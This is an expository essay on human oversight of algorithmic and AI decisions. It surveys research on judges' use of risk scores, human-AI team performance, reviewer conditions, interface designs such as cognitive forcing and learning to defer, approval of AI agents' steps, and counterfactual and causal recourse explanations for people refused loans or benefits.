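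In an experiment the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2025, about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either an ordinary system that discriminated or one programmed to be fair. They followed both systems equally often, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. With the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender, though their own prejudices still affected the results. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule the system.

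These professionals were free to reject the advice, but the fairness of the system the bank had bought seems to have mattered more for applicants than whether a banker checked its recommendation.

### When judges disagree with a score

Judges rarely follow risk scores automatically. Courts have used the scores for decades, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, conclude from a review of the research that they have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, partly because judges often overrule them. Seeing remorse in court, for example, may help a judge predict what a defendant will do, but tiredness or a dislike of the defendant's manner may also affect her decision.

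Green's pessimism about such overrides comes partly from experiments he ran with Yiling Chen. In 2019 they asked more than 500 online workers to predict whether American defendants would miss court or be rearrested before trial. Workers who saw a risk score predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the score itself. They couldn't tell when the score was accurate. Seeing it also led them to raise their estimates more for Black defendants and lower them more for white ones.

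In 2021 Green and Chen asked 2,140 people to make the decisions themselves, and found that seeing a score can change how people weigh different factors. Those who saw one put more weight on risk when deciding whom to detain, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 per cent. In a second task about government loans, the score made people more cautious, and they gave out 8.3 per cent less aid. None of the participants was a judge, and their decisions did not affect real defendants.

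A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment on real cases. The assessment uses a defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to estimate the risk that he will miss court, commit a crime, or commit a violent crime before trial. A formula then recommends either release on a signed promise to return or cash bail, which he must pay to be released. The judge saw this recommendation in about half of 1,891 cases, chosen at random.

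*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared a judge's decisions with and without a tool's recommendations. The judge's decision differed from what the tool would have recommended in 30 per cent of cases when the judge did not see the recommendation, and in about 25 per cent when the judge did. So the tool had some influence, but the study found no significant improvement in accuracy.

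As in the New York bail study, nobody knows how the other defendants would have behaved if the judge had released them without bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues get round this by comparing the two groups. Random assignment means that both should contain about the same share of defendants who would have behaved well if released. If the judge releases more of these people in one group, she must have demanded needless bail from fewer of them. The researchers can therefore tell whether the tool changes the number of mistakes she makes, though not how many she makes in total.

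The tool alone would have done worse than the judge because it would have imposed more needless bail, especially on non-white defendants. Llama 3, a language model, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts.

Differences in method may explain why this seems to conflict with Kleinberg's bail study, in which a model beat the judges. Kleinberg's team trained a much more sophisticated model and tested it in a simulation that controlled the jailing rate. The Wisconsin tool recommended bail in more than a third of cases, while the judge imposed it in about a quarter, with or without the tool's advice. If the county set a more lenient threshold, the tool might therefore recommend needless bail less often. The Wisconsin results also come from interim data. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found tentative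 signs that the tool made the judge more lenient with women, and stricter with men whom it rated as risky, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes.

Averages also hide large differences between judges. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges in an American city who could overrule an algorithm. When they overruled it, 90 per cent did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The other 10 per cent beat it on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking events. So a defendant's chance of a useful review depended heavily on which judge heard the case, much as Huq found for sentencing.

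Some overrides that look like prediction errors reflect a different aim. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges in Virginia often gave young offenders shorter sentences than their risk scores suggested. Young people do reoffend more often, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because the young are less to blame. The judges were considering what the defendants deserved as well as how likely they were to reoffend.

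One of the best examples of successful oversight comes from Allegheny County. Because of a fault, the county's software showed staff some incorrect risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval. Staff had other information about the family to compare the score with.

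### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well the two did together. In over 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, the AI gave advice and the human decided.

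Hedges' *g* is the gap between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. By this measure, the combinations of humans and AI beat humans alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but fell short of whichever was better alone, the humans or the AI, by 0.23.

The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One team used the same set-up for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to ignore the AI's advice. This weakens the case for human oversight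 as a safeguard, since deployers often buy a system because it is better than their staff.

These experiments mostly involved older systems that classify or predict. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also points out that the loss was no longer clear among studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. But in October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated their work for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found much the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35.

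The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents did most of the work on the update, including finding the papers and extracting the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two sets of studies agree strikingly closely, even though they share almost no studies and cover different kinds of AI.

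The relevant comparison depends on how the decisions would otherwise be made. If the law forbids a bank to leave loan decisions to software, the question is whether its staff decide better with AI than without it, and on average they probably do. If the bank would otherwise automate the decisions and adds a reviewer as a safeguard, the question is whether she and the AI together decide better than the AI alone. That comparison suggests that she may well lower accuracy.

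Neither figure shows that people should leave such decisions to machines. The experiments scored answers against a known correct answer, which a decision about mercy or hardship doesn't have. In most of the older experiments, the human and the AI each made the whole decision. The 2026 analysis found better results when they divided the work, though the division may not have caused the improvement. For example, a benefits office might let software check the arithmetic while an officer asks the claimant why she missed her appointment.

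### Two minutes per case

Sterz and colleagues argue that a reviewer can effectively reduce risks to people only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. These conditions partly overlap with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tests for meaningful human control, but they apply to the reviewer rather than the whole system.

Suppose the officer who sees the flag on the boiler loan has two minutes for each case, or 210 cases in a seven-hour day. She has causal power if she can change what happens. She can press "reject", but if the benefit still stops until a supervisor confirms her decision, the woman who receives it may miss her rent. Sterz and colleagues call an option that makes no real difference a "pseudo-option". Extreme time pressure can also remove the officer's causal power entirely, if the chance to intervene passes before she can act.

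Epistemic access means knowing enough about the case, the software and the effects of intervening. Two minutes may be enough for the officer to read "undeclared income: high risk" and glance at the payment, but probably not to open the sister's letter, find the rule on loans and check whether the amounts match. The label can also anchor her judgement, so that she notices whatever fits it. She would judge the case more independently if she formed her own view before seeing the label, though that would take up much of her two minutes.

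Self-control is a reviewer's ability to choose a course of action and carry it out. She may have plenty of it at nine in the morning and much less by her two-hundredth case, when she is exhausted. Boredom can also reduce it if nearly all of the AI's flags are correct.

Having fitting intentions means that she wants to do the job properly. If her manager counts only how many cases she clears, she has a reason to approve whatever she is given, even if she cares about claimants. If she must write a report only when she overrules the software, she may let through a flag she doubts. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that designers can help by making the work more satisfying, although they can't stop someone who intends to do it badly.

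The officer comes closest to meeting the causal power condition, which is also the easiest for the agency to advertise. Giving her ten minutes would improve her epistemic access but wouldn't change how her manager judges her. Sterz and colleagues reached these conditions by argument, drawing on earlier research, and deliberately leave open how much of each is enough. The conditions are therefore better for finding out why a reviewer fails than for certifying that she will succeed.

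These conditions also affect who is to blame. According to Sterz and colleagues, someone who meets the first three is morally responsible for reducing the risk, and oversight is effective when she also has the right intentions. By this test too, an officer who can't see what a payment was for isn't fully responsible. People in that position seem to feel this as well. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on overseeing drones in which participants without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had done less to cause a crash than those with one.

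### Humanwashing

An agency that gives its officer two minutes per decision can still tell the public that a human reviews every one. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares this to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how good they are for the environment. It accuses developers and commentators of using the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system look safe without saying what the human does or whether that has any effect.

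They also object to the word "loop". It suits a remotely controlled robot, whose sensors send information to a person, who sends instructions back. In a system that decides about people, the person who approves a decision may not see its results. When the officer approves the flag, the payment stops, but she may never learn that the €900 was a loan, so she has little chance to discover her mistakes. Wilson and colleagues note that people rarely describe the person being decided about as "in the loop".

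They don't count how many deployers do this, and they call for researchers to survey reviewers and observe them at work. For now, their accusation depends heavily on earlier findings by Green and by Vaccaro and colleagues.

One reply is that imperfect review is still worth having, because it corrects some errors and deters others. Staff in Allegheny County resisted faulty scores. In the example of the 10,000 cases, 500 people got a correct decision because somebody looked, and they would have reason to keep the review even though it barely improved the average. Review can also deter errors, because a company that expects an employee to read each file has a reason to keep proper evidence in it, and a manager may hesitate to order something cruel if the employee can refuse. Experiments miss these effects because they count only the errors that reach the reviewer, not those the deployer avoided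 because there was a reviewer.

This is a good reason to keep human review, but it doesn't justify advertising review that nobody has tested. A reviewer who almost never overrules the software deters very little, and she may even make the deployer less careful, because its managers expect her to catch any errors. Green's example is Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. The chief kept using the system, although he himself had said it was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

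A deployer could test whether human review improves decisions by having experts recheck a random sample, including both decisions the reviewer approved and those she changed. This would show how many of the software's errors she catches and how many of its correct results she makes wrong. Green proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that their oversight works before they use the software on anyone.

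## Which interfaces help the person who makes the decision?

A test like this may show that an officer approves nearly every flag, right or wrong. The agency could give her more time or change her screen, which in the boiler case showed only a label and a button. Designers have tried making reviewers think before they see such a label, explaining the label, replacing it with evidence, and sending reviewers only the cases they are likely to handle better than the software.

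### Deciding before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing means arranging a task so that a person has to stop and think before finishing it. The idea comes from medicine, where a doctor may have to rule out a second diagnosis before settling on the first.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared ways of showing an AI's suggestions to 199 online workers. For each photograph of a meal, the workers had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient three-quarters of the time, suggested a replacement and explained it. Some workers saw this suggestion immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

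When the AI was wrong, workers who saw its suggestion immediately chose the ingredient it named 64 per cent of the time. Forcing reduced this to 48 per cent and raised the rate at which workers found the right ingredient from 8 to 27 per cent. Workers with no AI found it 49 per cent of the time on the same questions, so forcing restored only part of the lost accuracy.

Over all the meals, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy, presumably because workers who resisted bad suggestions also rejected some good ones. Workers found the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with forcing and 56 per cent with plain explanations. They rated the forcing designs as more complex. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a deployer that chooses an interface by asking staff which they like may choose badly.

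Forcing was most helpful to people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition", so it may be less useful to a tired officer on their two-hundredth case. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on a task closer to decisions about people, in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients would be violent. AI recommendations biased their judgements, and three forcing designs failed to reduce that bias. People with a low need for cognition benefited least.

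Experts who decide before seeing an AI's advice can also give that advice too little weight. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who judged an image first made less use of the AI's advice, even when the AI was more accurate than they were.

### Explanations that are cheap to check

If the officer could see why the software flagged the €900, she might notice that the reason was bad. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this idea with beer reviews, book reviews, and questions from the American law school admission test. About 100 people used each design. Working alone, the AI and the participants were about equally accurate, which gave them a good chance of correcting each other.

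Advice with a confidence score helped people judge whether beer reviews were positive. They got 82 per cent right alone and 89 per cent with the advice, while the AI alone got 84 per cent. With an explanation added, they got 88 per cent. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, so the mistakes they made by following wrong advice offset the gains from following right advice. Explanations written by a human did no better.

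The researchers also tried an explanation that supported the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

Explanations seem to help when they make an AI's answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to find the way out of a maze with help from an AI that named an exit. A person has to solve the maze to check a bare answer, but only has to follow the line if the explanation draws the route. According to *AI Watchdog*, the five studies involved 731 people, and explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking took less effort than solving the task.

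"Payment pattern consistent with employment" fails this test, because the officer would have to investigate the claim herself. A screen that shows the sender's name, shows that no employer is on record, and links to the sister's letter would let her check the claim within seconds. But a score that combines hundreds of weak correlations can't be checked this way, and summarising it in a tidy sentence may only make it more persuasive.

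### Evidence instead of a verdict

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) thinks the problem with decision support starts with the recommendation itself. He imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster tells you what to do and then defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, without ever telling you what to choose. Most decision support works like Bluster. Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which would work like Prudence. It may narrow down the options, but the person chooses which ones to examine.

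When he asked the audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. But he recommends Prudence only for decisions that have fairly high stakes and come up rarely enough for someone to explore the options, which rules out an officer with 210 cases a day.

One way to produce the evidence is to calculate how strongly each fact supports each option. Le and colleagues use a measure called the weight of evidence. For a fact *x* and a hypothesis *h*, it is

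log [ P(*x* if *h* is true) ÷ P(*x* if *h* is false) ]

Suppose *h* is the hypothesis that the €900 was a loan. If close relatives send 40 per cent of loans but only 4 per cent of other payments, a sister's name on the transfer multiplies the odds of a loan by ten, which is a weight of +1 in base-ten logarithms. If the money also arrived on payday, as 5 per cent of loans and 50 per cent of other payments do, that fact has a weight of −1. The officer would see that the two facts cancel out, which a single label would have hidden, and would know that she had to open the letter.

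In one experiment, 302 people judged whether houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it, while another saw the evidence for all three prices and no prediction. The second group agreed with the AI's wrong predictions 53 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the first group, and took no longer to decide. It also disagreed with the AI's correct predictions slightly more often, 24 per cent of the time compared with 18 per cent.

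The AI was wrong about half of the houses, which favours any design that makes people rely on it less. If people followed wrong predictions and abandoned right ones at the same rates with an AI that was right nine times in ten, those who saw only evidence would make one of these errors in about 27 per cent of cases, compared with 23 per cent for those who saw a recommendation. People might behave differently with a better AI, but the advantage of showing only evidence clearly depends on how often the AI fails. Evidence can also mislead people. In a smaller follow-up study, the evidence for one expensive house pointed to a medium price, and every participant who saw it that way chose medium.

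*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from an AI that offers evidence for and against an answer without recommending one. Kornowicz gave 375 people in Germany 20 facts about each of four strangers and paid them up to £6 extra for estimating accurately whether each earned more than the median income. People who could open the AI's evidence had the worst average score, though the differences between groups could be due to chance. They took 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for people who saw only a recommendation, and only 63 per cent of them opened the evidence every time. When explaining their decisions, they mentioned about half as many of the strangers' characteristics as people without AI did. They may have left some of their thinking to the AI even though it never gave them an answer.

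Accuracy may also be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose two officers each review 100 dishonest claimants and 100 honest ones. One catches 80 of the dishonest and wrongly accuses 10 of the honest. The other catches 90 and wrongly accuses 20. Both are right 170 times out of 200, but the second accuses twice as many innocent people because she needs less evidence to accuse someone.

Psychologists separate these two things with signal detection theory. If *H* is the share of real cases a person catches and *F* the share of false alarms, then

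sensitivity *d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

threshold *c* = −½ [ *Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*) ]

where *Z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Both officers have a sensitivity of 2.12. The first has a threshold of +0.22 and the second of −0.22.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures in an experiment with 290 people in Britain. Participants judged whether a certain theme was present in sets of 16 words, and most groups had help from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. People required less evidence when they saw a recommendation, and least when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who explored evidence without a recommendation required about as much as people with no AI. They were also the slowest group, at 48.5 seconds per decision, while people who saw only a recommendation were the fastest, at 28.9 seconds. Accuracy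 was about the same in every group.

Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but their participants were lay people, some of whom knew more about the task than others. They also started out very cautious, so a lower threshold wasn't necessarily a worse one. When officers are looking for fraud, though, a screen that lowers their threshold leads them to accuse more honest claimants, and an agency that tracks only accuracy may never notice.

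Miller co-wrote both of the more favourable studies, while Kornowicz worked independently. The clinical case study *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) also warns that weighing evidence takes more effort and that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation. For now, evaluative AI seems worth trying when there are only a few difficult decisions a week, such as whether to take a child into care, but it seems a poor choice for a fraud queue.

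### Sending the reviewer the right cases

All these designs put every case in front of a person. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) points out that people use most machines without checking them constantly because the machines show when something is wrong. A radiologist, for example, can see when a patient moves during a scan and knows the image will be poor. AI systems rarely give such a signal, so a reviewer can't tell which outputs need checking.

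Learning to defer is meant to supply that signal. The system decides some cases itself and passes others to a person, based on estimates of how likely the system and the person each are to be right. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel named the approach in 2018.

Suppose a wrong decision counts as a loss of 100, each review counts as a loss of 5, and the reviewer is right 90 per cent of the time. Sending her a case has an expected loss of 0.10 × 100 + 5 = 15. If the AI is 80 per cent sure of its answer, deciding alone has an expected loss of 0.20 × 100 = 20, so it should send her the case. If it is 95 per cent sure, the expected loss of deciding alone is 5, so it should decide.

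In general, with *p* for the AI's chance of being right, *h* for the reviewer's, *L* for the cost of an error and *k* for the cost of a review, the system should defer when

*p* < *h* − *k* ÷ *L*

Here the dividing line is 0.90 − 0.05, or 85 per cent.

The answer depends on whose costs the agency includes in *L*, the cost of an error. If the agency counts only its own trouble in handling a complaint, an error might cost 20. The dividing line then falls to 65 per cent, so the software decides the 80 per cent case alone. If the agency also counts the claimant's missed rent and the debt that follows, an error might cost 500, and the line rises to 89 per cent with the same software and the same officer. Whoever sets *L* therefore decides how many claimants' cases go to a human, although *L* can look like a technical setting.

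The other numbers can be disputed too. The rule works only if the AI is right 80 per cent of the time when it is "80 per cent sure", and many systems are overconfident. The reviewer's 90 per cent is an average over all cases, but the cases she receives are likely to be harder. If she gets only 75 per cent of these right, sending her one has an expected loss of 30, and the AI should have kept the case it was 80 per cent sure of. The system therefore has to learn which kinds of case she judges well instead of relying on her average.

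In 2023 Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues tested a deferral system called CoDoC on past breast scans from Britain. In their simulation it reduced false alarms by a quarter without missing more cancers. Medical scans suit the method because doctors eventually find out who had cancer. A benefits agency seldom learns whether a payment it stopped was really a wage, so it has fewer known outcomes for training such a system.

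Deferral can fail the woman with the broken boiler. If the software can't distinguish loans from wages, it may calculate a 97 per cent chance that she is hiding income, and her case will never reach an officer. An agency could avoid this by letting the software continue payments on its own but having a person review every proposal to stop them. That would cost more, and the officer would again face a stream of flags.

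Working with an AI can also weaken the officer's skill. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study in which auditors who had mostly worked with decision support did audit tasks less well than others with similar experience. In another study, students who had written peer reviews with an AI's help wrote vaguer ones when that help was removed. Some lost skills don't matter, as Buijsman and colleagues accept, but a reviewer who sees only hard cases needs the judgement that people usually build on easy ones. An agency could send her a random sample of ordinary cases without the AI's answer, which would keep her in practice and show how accurate she is on her own.

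### Approving what an AI agent does

An AI agent may take dozens of steps before it does anything that looks like a decision. Suppose an agent handles a benefit review by opening the file, requesting bank statements, matching payments to employers, drafting a letter and stopping the payment. If it mismatches a payment in the third step, the letter will be wrong but may still read well. A caseworker who sees only the letter is no better able to check the decision than the officer with the label.

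Many agents therefore show a plan before they start. The caseworker could notice that the plan never mentions loans and add a step. But a plan is also AI output, and people can approve it without thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether making people answer questions about the plan helps. In the study, 214 people received plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before judging the draft, some people had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to say what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

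People who answered the questions about assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who answered the what-if questions, but neither group differed clearly from people who answered no questions. These results don't fully support the abstract's claim that the assumption questions reduced over-reliance most effectively. One analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks linked the assumption questions to less accurate feedback. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, although the group that got them accepted the most faulty drafts.

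Another safeguard is to make the agent ask permission as it works. If it asks before every step, the caseworker may approve forty requests in a morning, mostly to open files, and then approve a request to stop a payment out of habit. Anthropic said in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of the agent's permission requests. Many of those requests probably deserved approval, but someone who says yes that often may not read the next one carefully.

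Users also choose to be asked for permission less often as they gain experience. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users let Claude Code work without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This may suit programmers, who can run the code to see whether it works, but caseworkers have no similar test of whether a decision is fair, and may first learn of a mistake when someone phones to say they have no money.

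A better arrangement lets the agent read and draft freely but requires approval for steps that are consequential or hard to reverse. This keeps requests rare enough for the person to consider each one carefully. Deciding which steps qualify is difficult. Marking a claimant as "uncooperative" changes one database field, which the caseworker can change back, but another system may read that field overnight and cut the claimant's benefit.

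Undo has a similar limit, because the agency can restore a payment within minutes of finding a mistake but can't undo an eviction notice that arrived in the meantime. So an action should count as reversible only if its effects on the claimant can be reversed. Delaying the agent's letters and stop orders by a day can help in these cases, because it gives the caseworker time to withdraw them before they take effect.

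A pause button should stop the agent only where stopping is safe. If the agent has closed an old claim but not yet opened the new one, pausing there would leave the claimant without an open claim. The designer has to choose the safe stopping points in advance, and the caseworker needs to see which steps the agent has finished.

A log of the agent's work helps the person who makes the decision if she can understand it. A complete list of 600 database calls explains almost nothing to her. A useful entry might record that the agent treated a €900 transfer as wages because it found no other category, with a link to the transfer. The agent's own account of its reasons may be wrong, so the log should keep that account separate from the record of what the agent read and did.

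### What reviewers ask for

Most of these designs came from researchers. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked reviewers to design their own interfaces. In four workshops in 2025, twelve people with experience of marking in computer science or psychology oversaw an AI that had marked 82 student answers. They had 20 minutes, less than 15 seconds per answer.

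Most markers began by marking everything again themselves, which they found slow and frustrating. One said the layout of the answers had led them back to old marking habits. On reflection, they preferred to check the answers where the AI seemed most likely to be wrong or where a mistake would matter most, such as unusual answers, answers given full or zero marks, and answers from students who had narrowly failed.

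Their paper prototypes followed from this. All four groups added ways to sort or filter the answers, and several wanted confidence scores or highlighting of the words that determined a mark. Two groups removed the choice to accept or reject each mark and kept only a button to finish the whole task. That removes routine clicking, but it also means nobody explicitly approves any individual student's mark.

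The participants also wanted to feel less alone while they worked. One group designed a "Board of Shame" for sharing funny answers, and another added a penguin that danced when a student did well. The researchers warn that a humanlike AI may make the work more pleasant but also make the reviewer more biased.

We can't tell from the workshops whether any of this would catch more mistakes, because nobody tested the prototypes. The participants were all between 20 and 32, and they were marking tests rather than making decisions that affect someone's rent. But the workshops did show how a reviewer's motives can shape her work. One participant looked for answers that had been given too many marks, because that seemed efficient, and felt bad about lowering students' scores. Another looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed and enjoyed the task more, reasoning that extra marks do a student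 no harm. In effect, they gave different weight to the two kinds of error, and a student's result could depend on which of them reviewed the test.

The researchers drew twelve design considerations from what they heard and from a psychological theory of good work. One is to help reviewers see how their work affects the people concerned. The prototypes mostly did this by letting reviewers add encouraging comments or a smiley to a student's mark. A student who received the wrong mark would probably prefer a way to reply.

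## Which interfaces help the person the decision is about?

Before a student can reply to a wrong mark, she needs to know that software gave it, where it took marks off, and who will read her reply. A woman refused a loan by a bank needs the same information and probably has more at stake. To get the refusal reversed, she has to receive notice of it, understand it, check her data, challenge the refusal and get a new decision, and she can drop out at any of these steps.

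### Notice

People can contest a decision only if they know that it has happened and that there is a way to contest it. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites reports by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, that state governments using algorithms had failed to tell people about decisions or explain how to appeal. It also cites Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a moderation decision. These users often found no instructions for starting an appeal, and some complained that nobody had replied.

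The bank's letter or screen should tell the applicant what the bank has decided, whether software made or influenced the decision, how long she has to object, and where to send her objection. If the decision takes away something she already has, such as a benefit, the notice should reach her before she loses it.

### The smallest change that flips the result

Suppose the bank scores applicants with this formula, in which money is in thousands of euros:

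score = 0.5 × income + 2 × years in current job − 0.8 × debt

The applicant earns 40, has been in her job for two years and owes 10, so she scores 20 + 4 − 8 = 16, below the pass mark of 20. The bank could show her the formula, but lenders usually want to keep their models secret. Many models are also far more complicated than this one, and a list of a neural network's million parameters wouldn't help her understand the decision.

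Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a way round both problems. A counterfactual explanation tells a person how the facts about them would have had to differ to change the result, without describing how the model works inside. In their example, a bank tells someone who earns £30,000 and was refused a loan that it would have lent to them if they had earned £45,000. The applicant here would have passed with an income of 48.

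Usually many changes would flip the result, so Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest. If *x* is the person's data, *f* the model and *y′* the score she needs, they search for the altered data *x′* that minimise

λ × ( *f*(*x′*) − *y′* )² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The first part is large when the altered data give a score far from the one she needs. The second part, *d*, is the distance between the altered data and her real data. The computer repeats the search with increasing values of λ, which puts more weight on reaching the score, until it finds altered data whose score is close enough.

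Measuring the distance is awkward because a year in a job and a thousand euros are different kinds of thing. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies between people, and add up the results:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σ | *x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ | ÷ MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature *k*, which is the median of people's distances from the feature's median. Suppose it is 10 for income, 2 for years in the job and 5 for debt. The applicant could reach 20 by earning 8 more, which is a distance of 0.8, or by owing 5 less or staying two more years, each a distance of 1. The bank would tell her about her income because that is the smallest distance. If the bank's other applicants had more similar incomes, with a median deviation of 5, the same raise would be a distance of 1.6, and the bank would tell her about her debt or her job instead,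 even though her own situation was the same.

Counterfactuals can also expose a bad model. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance test scores. For two Black students with poor predictions, the smallest change that produced an average prediction was to raise their test score and change their race to white. A student who received that explanation would know that the prediction depended on race and could complain about it.

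### Changes a person can make

"If you were white" is useless as advice, though, and so is "if you were ten years younger". Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore search only among changes that a person can make. Recourse is her ability to get a better result by making one of them. They look for the action *a* that solves

minimise cost(*a*; *x*) subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = +1 and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*)

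Here +1 means approval, and *A*(*x*) is the set of actions open to a person with data *x*. A person's debt can fall, her level of education can only rise, and her race can't change. For linear models, which add up weighted features as the bank's formula does, the method can also prove that no permitted action would get her approved. The bank ought to know about such cases before it uses the model on anyone.

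The method can produce a "flipset", a list of changes that would each flip the decision. The applicant's flipset would list raising her income to 48, cutting her debt to 5, and reaching four years in her job. This is more useful than a single counterfactual because she may have options the bank can't know about, such as selling her car to cut her debt.

Some of the items are strange. One flipset in the study, for a 28-year-old, includes having one more payment 60 to 89 days overdue. This is absurd advice, but it is quite good evidence that something is wrong with the model.

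Ustun and colleagues also use the method to audit whole models. They trained one credit model on data from 112,500 people and another on the same data without the 14,380 people under 35, because lenders often have little data on young adults. They measured the difficulty of recourse by how many percentiles a person would have to move on at least one feature. The typical young adult who was refused would have to move 14 percentiles under the model trained on the full data, and 66 under the model trained without young adults.

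In another test, some people had no recourse because one of the model's inputs was whether they had ever defaulted on a loan. Ustun and colleagues point out that a lender could use recent defaults instead. But only the lender can make that change, so it wouldn't appear in an applicant's flipset.

### When one change causes another

The applicant follows the advice about income and finds a job that pays 8 more. Changing jobs also sets her years in the job back to zero.

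| What she does | Income | Years in job | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| Earns 8 more in the same job | 48 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Pays off 5 of her debt | 40 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Stays two more years | 40 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Moves to a job that pays 8 more | 48 | 0 | 10 | 16 |
| Stays one year and gets a raise of 4 | 44 | 3 | 10 | 20 |

She has done what the bank told her, and her score is still 16. The explanation was true, but it assumed that everything else would stay the same. If she stays in the new job for two years she will pass, but by then she would have passed in the old one too. A raise of only 4 after another year in her old job would have been enough, and the bank never mentioned it. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) uses a similar example to show that the features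 in a model often don't correspond to things a person can do.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, try to solve this with causal models. They look for the cheapest set of actions *A* after taking its side effects into account:

minimise cost(*A*; *x*) subject to *h*( *F*ₐ( *F*⁻¹(*x*) ) ) ≠ *h*(*x*)

Here *h* is the lender's model and *F* is a set of equations describing how a person's features affect each other. *F*⁻¹ works backwards from her data to whatever the equations don't explain about her, and *F*ₐ works forwards again after she has acted.

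In their example, a man earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender requires his salary plus five times his balance to reach $225,000, but his total is $200,000. Under an ordinary counterfactual, he would need to earn $100,000 or have $30,000 in the bank. But suppose people like him save 30 per cent of their salary. That accounts for $22,500 of his balance, so the other $2,500 must come from something else. If his salary rises to $85,000, his savings from salary rise to $25,500 and his balance to $28,000, which brings his total to $225,000. He therefore needs a raise of $10,000 instead of $25,000, though the example ignores how long the extra savings would take to build up.

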